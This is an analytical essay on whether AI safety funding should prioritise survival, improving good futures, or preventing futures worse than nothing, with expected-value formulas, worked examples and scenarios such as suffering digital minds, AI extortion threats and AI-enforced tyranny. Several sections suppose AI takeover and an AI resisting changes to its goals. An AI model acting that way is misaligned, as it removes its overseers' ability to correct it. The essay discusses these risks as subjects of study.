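# How Much Weight AI Safety Strategy Should Give to Futures Worse Than Nothing

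## What is being decided, and what counts as worse than nothing

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Anyone who divides money, staff or research time among safety projects has to decide how much weight to give futures worse than nothing, meaning futures with so much suffering, and so little good to offset it, that an empty universe would have been better. Advanced AI could bring about such futures. People in the field often justify their work on the grounds that the future could be vast and very good, so a catastrophe that cut it off would be an enormous loss, but this assumes that the future would be worth having.

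The decision is which of three kinds of work should get additional resources, such as one more grant from a foundation or one more researcher on a safety team.

Survival-focused work lowers the chance that the future disappears or gets stuck near zero value. One example is alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, when it aims to prevent an AI takeover that would fill the reachable universe with something worthless. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control of the future against humans' wishes.

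Value-quality work improves futures that avoid that fate, and it comes in two kinds. One kind, upside work, turns mediocre futures into very good ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests putting reauthorisation clauses into treaties on space resources and on the rights of digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience). A hasty first settlement would then lapse unless governments renewed it.

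Downside work makes net-negative futures, the ones worse than nothing, less likely or less bad. The *Research* page of the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works on worst-case outcomes from AI, prominently features "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to the way AI systems bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. For instance, two systems that threaten each other over a resource might commit in advance to renegotiate before either carries out its threat.

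### Fixing the zero

Comparing the three kinds of work requires a scale with a zero point. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) assigns 0 to the total extinction of Earth-originating life and 1 to the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Value here means the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the universe. A future without such life therefore has a value of 0, and a net-negative future is one whose total value is below 0.

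Gambles define the values between 0, for extinction, and 1, for the best feasible future. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* counts a near-best future as more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. So a future worth 0.4 is exactly as good as a 40% chance of the best feasible future and a 60% chance of extinction.

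The same device reaches below zero. Take some terrible future, and ask how high the chance *p* of the best feasible future would have to be before a gamble between the two was exactly as good as extinction. The terrible future's value *v* then solves

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × *v* = 0, which gives *v* = −*p* / (1 − *p*).

Someone who would accept even odds puts the terrible future at −1. Someone who would hold out for a 90% chance of the best puts it at −9, and at 99% the figure is −99. The scale has a top by construction, but nothing gives it a bottom. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* argues that badness almost certainly has no lower bound, since one can always add more awful things to a world. (Some moral views cannot rank every pair of outcomes, and for them no scale of this sort exists.)

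Zero has to stand for something like everyone ceasing to exist painlessly tomorrow, because an extinction that came after a billion pleasant years would score above zero and a drawn-out, agonising one would score below it. A universe without Earth's descendants may also still be inhabited. Forethought puts the odds at about even that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos if no Earth-originating intelligence did. A future in which an AI covered the galaxies with paperclips could then score well below zero even if the AI made nobody suffer, because it would have displaced aliens who would have used the resources well.

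The correction can also go the other way. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, supposes that colonisation guided by human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering and colonisation by aliens would cause 1 unit. Human colonisation is then better if the chance that aliens would otherwise come exceeds 50%. If there is also a 50% chance that humans lose control of their expansion and it goes as badly as the aliens' would, the threshold rises to 75%. If we leave aliens aside, zero is the value of an empty future.

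A funder usually compares options by expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A 50% chance of a future worth 0.4 and a 50% chance of one worth −0.1 average out at 0.15, so expected value can be positive even when there is a large chance of a future worse than nothing. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) accepts that expected happiness probably exceeds expected suffering if the two count equally. But it adds that the median future is less likely to be positive, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely and enormously happy scenarios.

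### Far below the best, and still above zero

A future can fall far short of what it could be and still be one that almost anyone would be glad to live in. Falling short is therefore different from being worse than nothing, though the two are easy to confuse.

Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy, free to live as they like, and at peace, with little suffering among animals or digital minds. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. The common-sense utopia stays in one solar system and would achieve far less. Its value is still above zero, because leaving other galaxies unused doesn't make its people any less happy.

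A toy model in the same essay gives another reason the future might disappoint. It treats the value of the future as the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but one low factor is enough to make the product low. The expected value of the future is therefore only about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the alternatives reaches just 0.034. The model cannot produce a negative value, because a product of positive factors is always positive. Arguments of this type are evidence that there is a lot to gain from upside work. They provide very little evidence about whether the future could fall below zero, since that would require actual bad things in quantities that outweigh the good.

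Where the line falls also depends on what one thinks makes a life worth adding. On "critical-level" views in population ethics, a life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds a set threshold. Forethought notes that a future full of happy but very short-lived digital minds could be negative on such a view. Most people find it easier to agree about very bad lives. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, gives the example of chickens in battery cages, whose lives many people judge so bad that it would be better not to bring the birds into existence. Calling a future net-negative applies the same judgement to everything that happens from now on.

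### S-risks and existential catastrophes

An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed so far. Because the definition covers only the amount of suffering, an s-risk can come true in a future that is good overall. Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already has 10^35 happy ones. That would be more suffering than has ever existed on Earth, but there would be ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one, so the future would be worse than nothing only if suffering counted vastly more than happiness.

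A future can also be worse than nothing without containing astronomical amounts of suffering. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and Forethought thinks this may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. Another hundred years of the same, followed by extinction, might well be such a future.

The older and better-known term is existential catastrophe. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a risk that intelligent life from Earth is wiped out, or that it survives but permanently loses most of what it could have become. Extinction and a world tyranny that never ends would both be existential catastrophes. An s-risk that comes true would usually be one too. Daniel presents s-risks as the worst subclass of existential risks, and Grey and Segerie (2025) also treat them as a special class in *The AI Risk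 Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook. The terms apply to some sample futures as follows.

| Future | Value | Astronomical suffering? | Existential catastrophe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All Earth-originating intelligent life dies out soon | Zero | No | Yes |
| Common-sense utopia that never leaves the solar system | Above zero | No | Only if scale matters a great deal |
| 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones | Above zero on most weightings | Yes | No |
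| A century more of factory farming, then extinction | Possibly below zero | No | Yes |
| Galaxies full of suffering digital minds, with little else | Below zero | Yes | Yes |

The last column is the least useful for this decision because it groups a future worth 0 with a future worth −50. Forethought uses a narrower category, counting the future as lost only if events essentially guarantee a value within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A strongly net-negative future falls outside that range, so work to prevent one counts as improving the future's quality. But if value grows in proportion to resources, the range includes both the common-sense utopia and a hell confined to one planet. "Near zero" on this scale means that a future's value, positive or negative, is small compared with what the cosmos could hold, though it can still be very large compared with anything in history.

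### Human extinction is not total extinction

The word "extinction" is also ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters more for AI than for any other risk. It can mean human extinction, which is the end of the human lineage, including any post-humans and uploaded minds, or total extinction, which is the end of all Earth-originating intelligent life, including AI. Human extinction can happen without total extinction. AI systems might take over and run their own civilisation for as long as they could. A pandemic might kill every human but leave other species alive, and Forethought thinks it more likely than not that some other animal would eventually build a civilisation in our place. Forethought also points out that a misaligned AI might take everything of value but still keep some humans alive, much as humans conserve giant pandas.

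The zero point refers to total extinction, which fits awkwardly with the usual picture of AI safety as the prevention of extinction. If AI carries on after humans, the future is not empty, and most alignment work improves a future that will exist anyway, by changing who controls it, rather than preventing an empty one. Forethought accepts the point: if survival meant avoiding a future of literally zero value, then arguably almost all current work aimed at the long term would count as work on the future's quality. Its 0.1-point band moves the prevention of a worthless AI takeover back to the survival side, where most people in the field would expect it.

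An example with made-up numbers shows how much a project's value can depend on whether some futures are worse than nothing. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a human-controlled future is worth 0.2, and there is a 50% chance of AI takeover if intelligent life continues. Consider two projects that could both be described as reducing extinction risk. The first cuts the chance of takeover by one percentage point. The second cuts the chance of total extinction by one percentage point and leaves the odds of takeover unchanged. If AI-controlled futures are worth 0, the first project gains 0.002 and the second gains 0.001, since half of the futures it saves are worth nothing. If AI-controlled futures are worth −0.2, the first project's gain doubles to 0.004, while the second gains nothing because the good and bad futures it saves cancel out.

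It helps to ask whether a project makes it more likely that there is a future at all, makes human control more likely, improves futures that humans control, or improves futures that AI controls. Many projects do several of these.

### From Bostrom's rule to s-risks

The best-known statement of the survival-first approach is Bostrom's. "Astronomical Waste" argued that for utilitarians who add up wellbeing and are neutral about risk, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". A later rule of thumb, Maxipok, generalised this: when acting for the impartial good, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule makes sense if futures are either very good or nearly worthless, so that the only useful thing anyone can do is make the very good ones more likely. Forethought criticises the rule using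 the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable. Under Maxipok, this government would be worth creating, even though it would lower expected value from 99% to 95% of what civilisation would be worth if it survived without it.

That objection concerns futures above zero, but people worried about suffering had already raised a different one. From 2011 on, Tomasik urged people to make a spacefaring future more humane if it happens, rather than to make sure it happens. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits Tomasik with essentially coining the term for risks of vast suffering (s-risks). In a 2016 article, the center objected that Bostrom's definition lumps vast suffering together with extinction. It compared reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over the possible futures, which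 is worthwhile only if the average prize is positive by the buyer's own values. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017), published in a computing journal, then argued that s-risks are comparable in severity to the extinction risks that dominated discussion of superintelligent AI.

None of this makes s-risks a priority by definition. Daniel, speaking for the same organisation when it was called the Foundational Research Institute, called it a flawed argument to go from "these are the worst risks" to "preventing them is the best thing to do". Priority also depends on how probable the risks are, how likely extra work is to help, and how many people are already doing it. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, gives a further reason to consider suffering, extinction and missing happiness together, since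 measures against one may make another more likely.

For a funder with one more unit of effort, then, the answer depends on a series of choices:

1. How to work out expected value once some of the futures that survival-focused work rescues may be below zero.
2. How likely net-negative futures are and how bad they could get, judging by the ways AI might produce them and by the estimates that experts have given.
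3. How much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering.
4. Whether very bad outcomes deserve more weight than their probabilities alone would give them.
5. What to do when nobody can defend a single probability for such outcomes.
6. Which kinds of safety work change the odds of good futures, which change the odds of bad ones, and which do both.
7. How to divide the effort, given all of the above and what other funders already support.

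## Working out the expected value with bad futures included

To compare the three kinds of work, we need a formula that turns a change in the odds into a change in expected value. MacAskill (2025) gives a simple one in *Better Futures*, the series that includes Forethought's essays on the zero point and on near-best futures. The philosopher William MacAskill derived it with the economist Philip Trammell. It multiplies the chance of avoiding a near-zero future this century by the expected value of the future if we avoid one.

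### Deriving the formula

MacAskill and Trammell first split the future at the year 2100. They are writing for longtermists, who think that the best thing to do now depends mainly on its effects in the very long run, so they set aside everything before that date. What comes afterwards depends on whether civilisation survives the century:

expected value = (chance of survival × expected value given survival) + (chance of non-survival × expected value given non-survival)

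For now, survival means that nothing has happened by 2100 to lock in a future worth zero, so the second bracket is zero by definition.

Civilisation could also survive this century and die out in a later one. But if almost all value lies in the distant future, a civilisation that lasts a few hundred more years is worth close to nothing on this scale, so that case can be left out too. Three factors remain: the chance of surviving this century, the chance of surviving for roughly a billion years after that, and the expected value of a future that manages both. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody can now change the second factor, so it multiplies the value of every option by the same amount, and leaving it out doesn't affect which option is best.

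The last step loosens the meaning of zero to Forethought's band of 0.1 percentage points, so a future counts as lost if events have essentially guaranteed it a value between −0.001 and 0.001. The result is

expected value ≈ *S* × *F*

where *S*, for Surviving, is the chance of avoiding a near-zero future this century, and *F*, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we avoid it.

If *S* = 80% and *F* = 10%, which are close to MacAskill's own views, the future is worth 0.08. Raising *S* by one percentage point gives 0.81 × 0.10 = 0.081, a gain of 0.001. Raising *F* by one percentage point gives 0.80 × 0.11 = 0.088, a gain of 0.008. A point of *F* is therefore worth eight times as much as a point of *S*, and in general the ratio is *S* divided by *F*.

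MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal proportional reductions in how far *S* and *F* fall short of their maximums. *S* is 20 percentage points short and *F* is 90. Closing 1% of the gap raises expected value by 0.0002 for *S* and by 0.0072 for *F*, which is 36 times as much. The ratio is the same if each gap is closed completely with the other factor unchanged, for gains of 0.02 and 0.72. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating every near-term risk to survival.

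These ratios are very sensitive to the starting numbers. With *S* at 65% and *F* at 50%, the proportional ratio is only 1.9, and with *S* at 99% and *F* at 1% it is 9,801. MacAskill and Trammell think the right figure is around 100. The ratio can also fall below one. If *S* is 10% and *F* is 50%, raising *S* by a point adds five times as much value as raising *F* by a point. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the post that launched the series, MacAskill accepts that the argument fails for people who think doom is very likely. The ratios also leave out difficulty, and raising *F* by a point may be much harder than raising *S* by a point.

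### Bad futures count as survival

MacAskill and Trammell state that they "assume that F is currently positive". All the comparisons above depend on this assumption. If *F* were negative, raising *S* would lower expected value, and so would a project that eliminated extinction risk.

The *Better Futures* essays don't argue for the assumption, because the series is about making good futures better. When a reader challenged it the following year in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, replied that the series leaves out negative futures to keep the argument focused (Moorhouse, 2026). He added that neither he nor his co-author thinks such futures are very unlikely or worth ignoring.

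Strongly net-negative futures lie outside the band, so an AI takeover that filled the galaxies with suffering would count as surviving, even if every human died, and would lower *F* in the formula. A takeover that filled them with something worthless would count as not surviving. MacAskill and Trammell admit this is unintuitive. They considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but found the border too blurry. Also, not all futures outside human control would be worth roughly zero, and they think some people should work to improve those futures.

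*S* is therefore a poor measure of success. Suppose a project can't prevent an AI takeover but can ensure that the AI creates nothing instead of billions of suffering minds. The project lowers *S*, because a future that counted as surviving no longer does, but it raises expected value, because a future worth 0 has replaced one worth less than 0.

### Which futures a rescue saves

The formula also assumes that a rescued future is an average one. MacAskill and Trammell doubt this because a world that only just escapes catastrophe is probably in poor shape in other ways.

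Their example has two equally likely states of the world. In the well-run state, *F* is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run state, *F* is 1% and the risk is 38%. As before, *F* averages 10% and the risk averages 20%. Now suppose we learn that our project prevented a catastrophe. The chance of a badly run world that faces a catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19, and the chance of a well-run world that faces one is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. The probability that we are in the badly run world is therefore 0.19 / 0.20 = 95%. The expected value of the future we rescued is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, so raising *S* is worth only about a fifth of what the simple formula gives.

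(Strictly, the drop is a little larger. *F* is an average over the futures that survive, and well-run worlds survive more often, so the uncorrected figure in this example should be 12%.)

The size of this correction depends on the catastrophe. An asteroid is no more likely to head for a badly run world than for a well-run one, so a project that deflects it probably saves something close to an average future. War is more likely where governments are already failing to cooperate, so a project that prevents one probably saves a worse future than average. A rescued world may also soon be lost to another catastrophe. If we don't know how high the yearly risk is, the worlds that had a catastrophe to prevent are mostly ones where the risk is high.

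One argument supports correcting in the other direction. We don't know how much capability a given amount of computation could yield with the best possible algorithms. If it could yield a great deal, AI could become dangerous faster, which makes a takeover more likely, but each unit of computation could also produce more value in a good future. Preventing a takeover would then tend to save the worlds with the most to gain. MacAskill and Trammell find this argument less convincing because they are unsure how strong those links are, but they call the matter debatable.

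The correction could even take *F* below zero. In worlds at high risk of catastrophe, powerful actors may also threaten one another with vast suffering. MacAskill and Trammell accept that, on some moral views, preventing a catastrophe could therefore be bad even though the average future is better than extinction. A commenter on the launch post objected that survival might turn out badly, while promoting flourishing was more robustly good. MacAskill agreed and said this was part of the reason for working on the subject. Another commenter, Ben West, pointed out that work on flourishing can backfire too. Legal rights might protect digital minds from harm, but if digital minds vastly outnumbered humans, as they could, the same rights would leave humans with almost no power.

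A more radical objection is that averting an early extinction may hardly improve the future. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that lowering the risk of extinction in the next few decades makes futures with near-zero value less likely, but needn't make enormously valuable futures much more likely. For example, the last human might die in 2050 instead of 2049. The post compares the displaced probability to a pen missing from a desk, which is far more likely to be elsewhere in the house than on Mars.

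This objection is a good one against projects that only postpone a disaster, and the *S* × *F* formula leaves it out by assuming that nobody can affect later survival. It is weaker when civilisation faces a danger only once, such as the first handover of power to AI systems. A civilisation that gets past such a danger can go on to any of the futures that were open to it before, including the enormous ones. If the objection does hold, it applies to vast bad futures as well as vast good ones, since the rescue makes neither more likely.

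### If someone else would take our place

Some other animal might also eventually build a civilisation if humans died out. Suppose there is a 60% chance of this after a pandemic that killed only humans. Cutting the risk of that pandemic by one percentage point would then raise *S* by only 0.4 points.

Aliens lower *F*. MacAskill and Trammell suppose that, in our absence, aliens would use a fraction *A* of the resources we would have used. They assume that the two civilisations would split contested resources evenly if they met, that both would use them equally well, and that value is proportional to resources. Some of what we achieve then only replaces what the aliens would have achieved. If *f* is the expected value of our future before this correction, and *f*\* is the value of a best feasible one, then

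*F* = (*f* − *fA*/2) / (*f*\* − *fA*/2)

With *f* = 0.1, *f*\* = 1 and *A* = 0.5, *F* falls from 10% to 7.7%.

A worthless AI takeover that displaced aliens would score below zero, so preventing one would count as raising *F*. MacAskill and Trammell don't want to make the case for work on flourishing by relabelling alignment research, so for this comparison they set zero at the value of a takeover by non-sentient AIs that spread and pursue a valueless goal.

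That is a fair way to compare alignment with other work, but it would mislead anyone asking whether the future might be worse than nothing. With the numbers just used, extinction would score 0.025, because it leaves the aliens more room than the takeover does. A future that scored between 0 and 0.025 would therefore be worse than extinction, despite its positive score.

The equal-use assumption may also be wrong. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, suggest that aliens, another Earth species or an uncontrolled AI might do worse with space than our descendants would, which is a reason to value survival more. If we leave aliens out again, the two zero points are the same.

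### Looking inside the average

An *F* of 10% could mean that every future in which we survive is worth exactly 0.1, so none is worse than nothing. It could also be the average of very different futures. The example below uses made-up numbers, with *S* = 0.8 and three possible futures given survival.

| Future | Chance given survival | Overall chance | Value | Contribution to expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
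| Great | 10% | 8% | +0.8 | +0.064 |
| Mediocre | 80% | 64% | +0.05 | +0.032 |
| Bad | 10% | 8% | −0.2 | −0.016 |
| Near zero (not surviving) | | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100% | | +0.080 |

Given survival, the average is 0.08 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.10, so *F* is 10% and the total is 0.08, as in MacAskill and Trammell's illustration. Most of the value comes from a great future with only an 8% chance of happening. The bad future is just as likely and cancels one sixth of the value of the other two futures (0.016 out of 0.096).

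*The case for trying to make good futures better*, a 2026 post by a member of Forethought's staff, uses a similar model without a bad future. It assigns a 10% chance to extinction and, given survival, a 10% chance to a near-best future and a 90% chance to one worth 1% as much. Preventing extinction helps in that model whatever the probabilities. Adding a bad future makes this depend on the probabilities and values assigned to each future.

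Consider three changes to the example:

- Removing all risk of a near-zero future raises *S* from 0.8 to 1, and the total from 0.08 to 0.10. The gain is 0.02.
- Moving 5 points of probability from the bad future to the mediocre one, which halves the chance of the bad future given survival, raises *F* by 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. Multiplied by *S*, the gain is 0.01.
- Moving 5 points from the mediocre future to the great one raises *F* by 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375, for a gain of 0.03.

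These changes may not require the same resources, so the ranking is not yet a recommendation. The first is also much larger than the others because it eliminates a whole category of risk. It shifts 20 percentage points of probability to survival, with 2 going to great futures, 16 to mediocre ones and 2 to bad ones, so even complete success at ensuring survival makes a bad future more likely.

The correlation problem can reorder the list. If rescued futures are worth 0.019 on average instead of 0.10, removing all risk of a near-zero future gains only 0.0038, less than halving the chance of the bad future would gain. If rescued futures had a 2% chance of being great, a 68% chance of being mediocre and a 30% chance of being bad, their average value would be −0.01, and rescuing them would be slightly harmful in expectation.

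Many real projects change both *S* and *F*. Forethought splits the effect of any such project exactly:

gain = (change in *S* × old *F*) + (new *S* × change in *F*)

Emergency powers might raise *S* from 0.80 to 0.82 but entrench a worse government, lowering *F* from 0.10 to 0.095. The rise in *S* adds 0.002 to the expected value. The fall in *F* is smaller and easy to overlook, but it subtracts 0.0041, so the powers do more harm than good.

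### How bad the bad future is

The value of −0.2 was a mild choice. By the gamble test for negative values, someone who assigns it thinks a one-in-six chance of the best feasible future would just make up for a five-in-six chance of the bad one. The next table keeps every probability the same and changes only how bad the bad future is.

| Value of the bad future | *F* | Total value | Remove all near-zero risk | Move 5 points from bad to mediocre | Move 5 points from mediocre to great |
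| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| −0.7 | 0.05 | 0.04 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| −2 | −0.08 | −0.064 | −0.016 | +0.082 | +0.03 |

On a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1, downside work starts to gain more than survival-focused work when the bad future is worth about −0.37, and it gains as much as upside work at −0.7. At −1.2, *F* reaches zero and survival-focused work gains nothing in the long run. The gain from upside work stays at 0.03 throughout because it doesn't depend on the value of the bad future.

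Someone who values the bad future at −1.2 would need about a 55% chance of the best feasible future to offset the risk, whereas the first person needed only a one-in-six chance. Two people could easily differ this much about the same future even if they agreed on every probability. Giving suffering more weight than happiness likewise makes the bad future's value more negative.

A negative *F* would not be enough to decide how to act. The formula leaves out everything before 2100, including the deaths of people now alive, and MacAskill stresses that obligations to present people generally favour work on survival. He also doesn't claim that we should maximise good outcomes by any means.

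Depth matters as much as probability because the sum depends on their product. Doubling the depth of the bad future from −0.2 to −0.4 lowers *F* from 0.10 to 0.08. Doubling its chance instead, at the expense of the mediocre future, lowers *F* to 0.075. Unlike probability, which can't exceed 100%, depth has no limit. If the great future keeps its 10% chance, a bad future worth −0.2 must have a 50% chance to bring *F* down to zero. The required chance falls to 10% at −1.2, 1.4% at −9, and about one in 800 at −99.

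Forethought gives an extreme example. Suppose that a common-sense utopia in one solar system is already close to the best possible future, so settling more galaxies adds almost no value. Suppose also that badness grows in proportion to the number of victims, without limit. A hell that used all of the roughly 10^22 star systems within reach would then be more than 10^22 times as far below zero as the best future is above it, so a chance of more than one in 10^22 of such a hell would make the expected value of survival negative.

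Forethought presents this as a problem for anyone who defends Bostrom's rule by assuming a low upper limit on value. The result depends on limiting how good a future can be but not how bad. If good also grows with the resources devoted to it, the value of the best future grows along with the badness of the worst, and a chance of one in 10^22 is no longer enough to determine the result.

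## How a future shaped by AI could fall below zero, and why it might not

Two rows of the table differ only in the value they give the bad future in the running example, which is −0.2 in one and −2 in the other. To judge which values are realistic, we need to know how such a future could come about. If value grows with the resources available, misery on a single planet is close to zero on a scale that runs up to a well-used cosmos. A strongly negative future therefore requires vast numbers of minds that can suffer, someone with the resources to create them or keep them suffering, and nobody both able and willing to intervene.

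Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* sorts the causes of suffering by intention. Suffering can be a side effect of some large project, someone can inflict it on purpose, or it can go on in nature because nobody intervenes. AI makes the first two more dangerous. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software, so a harmful practice could spread much faster than if it depended on human labour. An AI that judges plans by its current goal also has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, so a bad goal could last.

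### Digital minds that nobody protects

A civilisation with advanced AI might run enormous numbers of digital minds as workers, subjects of scientific simulations or characters in games. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, call these minds sentient "tools". They think the tools could outnumber the people in charge many times over, in which case the value of the future would depend mostly on how the tools fared.

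For digital minds to make the future worse than nothing, they must be able to suffer, which only some theories of consciousness allow. They must also be useful enough to build, have lives that are bad on balance, and lack the power to do anything about it. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) describes this powerlessness as a divergence between patiency and agency, meaning that the beings who can be harmed are not the ones who can act. A program whose owner can pause, edit and restart it can't quit a terrible job the way a human worker can.

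The best evidence that people would tolerate this is how they already treat animals. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, suggests that this "abysmal" treatment may be a bad sign for artificial minds that we would view mainly as tools. Moral progress may not help these minds much. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, points out that oppressed groups have won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do that, and developers could design digital minds that never complain. MacAskill also told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that there is no vision of what a good society with humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

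Still, people's indifference to a being doesn't by itself make its life bad. Farm animals got their capacity for pain from evolution, which may have made suffering more intense than pleasure. Digital minds needn't inherit that imbalance, and their designers could make them content or leave out sentience. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think people who cared even a little would probably give their tools lives worth living. But a little concern might not be enough if misery made digital workers even slightly more productive. Farmers never set out to hurt chickens, but they crowd the birds together because it is cheaper.

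### Suffering as a by-product

An AI could also fill the universe with suffering even if none of its goals concerned minds. Suppose an AI takes over and pursues something worthless, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It might run huge numbers of subordinate programs to plan and build on that scale, and some of them might be sentient. It might also simulate evolution in detail, and the simulated animals could suffer as real ones do.

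A goal with no natural stopping point would make the suffering vast, because the AI would have a use for every galaxy within reach. But the most efficient programs for the job may feel nothing, in which case the takeover would be worth zero rather than less than zero. Nobody knows which is more likely, because nobody knows which computations are conscious. An AI that merely uses minds also has no reason to make them as miserable as possible, so it would probably cause far less suffering per unit of resources than someone who wanted to hurt them.

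It is hard to say whether this would be worse than leaving humans in charge. Brauner and Grosse-Holz hold that a future guided by human values would be better on almost every moral view, because an indifferent AI would give no weight to the welfare of the minds it created. Anthis finds the comparison extremely unclear if only the total amount of suffering matters. Humans could also cause a great deal of suffering by accident, for example by spreading wildlife beyond Earth. A one-in-a-million chance that our descendants fill a million Earth-sized planets with wild animals, or simulate as many, adds an average of one Earth's worth of wildlife. That would cancel the benefit of ending all wild animal suffering on Earth.

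### Threats that someone carries out

Agents that want different things can bargain, and they can also threaten each other. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources. The threat works even if Alice doesn't enjoy cruelty, as long as Bob hates it, she has the means, and he believes she would go through with it. Digital minds could make the means very easy to obtain. Anthis describes an agent that threatens to torture many simulated copies of a rival unless the rival gives up some of its territory in space.

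In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton treats conflict between highly capable AI systems as a puzzle, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. Clifton defines costly conflict as an outcome that every party likes less than some available alternative, and asks why rational, intelligent agents would end up there. States can end up at war because they disagree about who would win, or because one expects to grow stronger and can't credibly promise not to take advantage later. Both problems could be acute with AI, whose abilities are hard to measure and can grow quickly. Clifton adds that a conflict we would find costly might not be costly by the AI systems' own standards.

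Threats could lead to extreme suffering, because a threat works better the worse it is. Anthis notes that agents might prevent threats by committing in advance, for instance to norms of non-intervention. An AI might also alter its own goals so that blackmail no longer worked on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill are less hopeful. They aren't sure everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. People with good values may also be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit they haven't looked deeply into the subject. There is very little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

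### Cruel or fanatical rule that lasts

Tyrannies have so far ended because rulers die, subjects rebel or neighbours invade. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) explains why MacAskill thinks AI could remove most of these limits. A regime could write its values into AI systems that enforce them and that nobody can overthrow. Its leaders could live indefinitely or design a next generation that agreed with them, and a digital ruler might keep the same values for millions of years. If one government ruled the world, or if star systems turned out to be easier to defend than to attack, no outsider could intervene.

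For a permanent regime to make the future worse than nothing, its rulers would have to want suffering, or be willing to cause it on a huge scale. Anthis lists revenge, justice, religion and pure sadism among the possible motives. A sincere belief that heretics deserve endless punishment could do as much harm as sadism. The regime would also have to expand. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst* gives an inescapable global dictatorship and sadists with advanced technology as examples of what could go wrong, but counts such a future as an s-risk only if the suffering is astronomical, for instance because it spreads to other planets.

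The main safeguard is that few people seek misery for its own sake. A ruler who wanted power, wealth and admiration might treat outsiders badly without creating torture on a galactic scale. Dividing power among many people would also help. A surprising number of those who read drafts of Forethought's essay thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is good and doing it. Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree, because people with power may have no interest in learning what is good.

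### Goals that almost match ours

An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would value minds only as tools. An AI whose goals came close to human values would care about minds much more, because human values are largely about people existing, staying alive and having certain experiences. A mistake in those goals could therefore lead to a worse future than goals unrelated to ours. For example, an AI that valued the number of living humans and their continued survival, but misjudged what makes a life good, might fill space with people who want to die but can't.

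For such a "near miss" to happen, developers would have to get most of a goal right, make an error that affects suffering, and then lose the ability to correct it. Anthis points out that strong optimisation could turn small gaps between what people intend and what is valuable into enormous ones. But most near misses may just be disappointing. An AI that slightly undervalued novelty would produce a future that was dull rather than hellish, and nobody has shown what share of possible errors would be catastrophic. This argument has less support than the one about digital workers, which at least has a precedent in factory farming.

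Near misses are one reason why success at alignment doesn't determine whether the future is worse than nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers solving alignment neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI. Cruel people could give an obedient AI cruel instructions. An AI that shared ordinary human values exactly might neglect animals and digital minds, as most humans do. However, an AI that escaped human control might have no tendency to cause suffering.

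### Why good may get more effort than harm

Brauner and Grosse-Holz base their case for a positive future on what future agents will want. They compare those agents' preferences about the world with the preferences we would have after ideal reflection. The two are parallel if future agents value what we would value, anti-parallel if they value exactly what we would find bad, and orthogonal if they care about things that are neutral to us. Very few of the countless possible goals are the exact opposite of ours. Agents who reflect carefully will probably end up with values that overlap with ours. An AI takeover or random value drift will probably lead to goals that are unrelated to ours rather than opposed to them.

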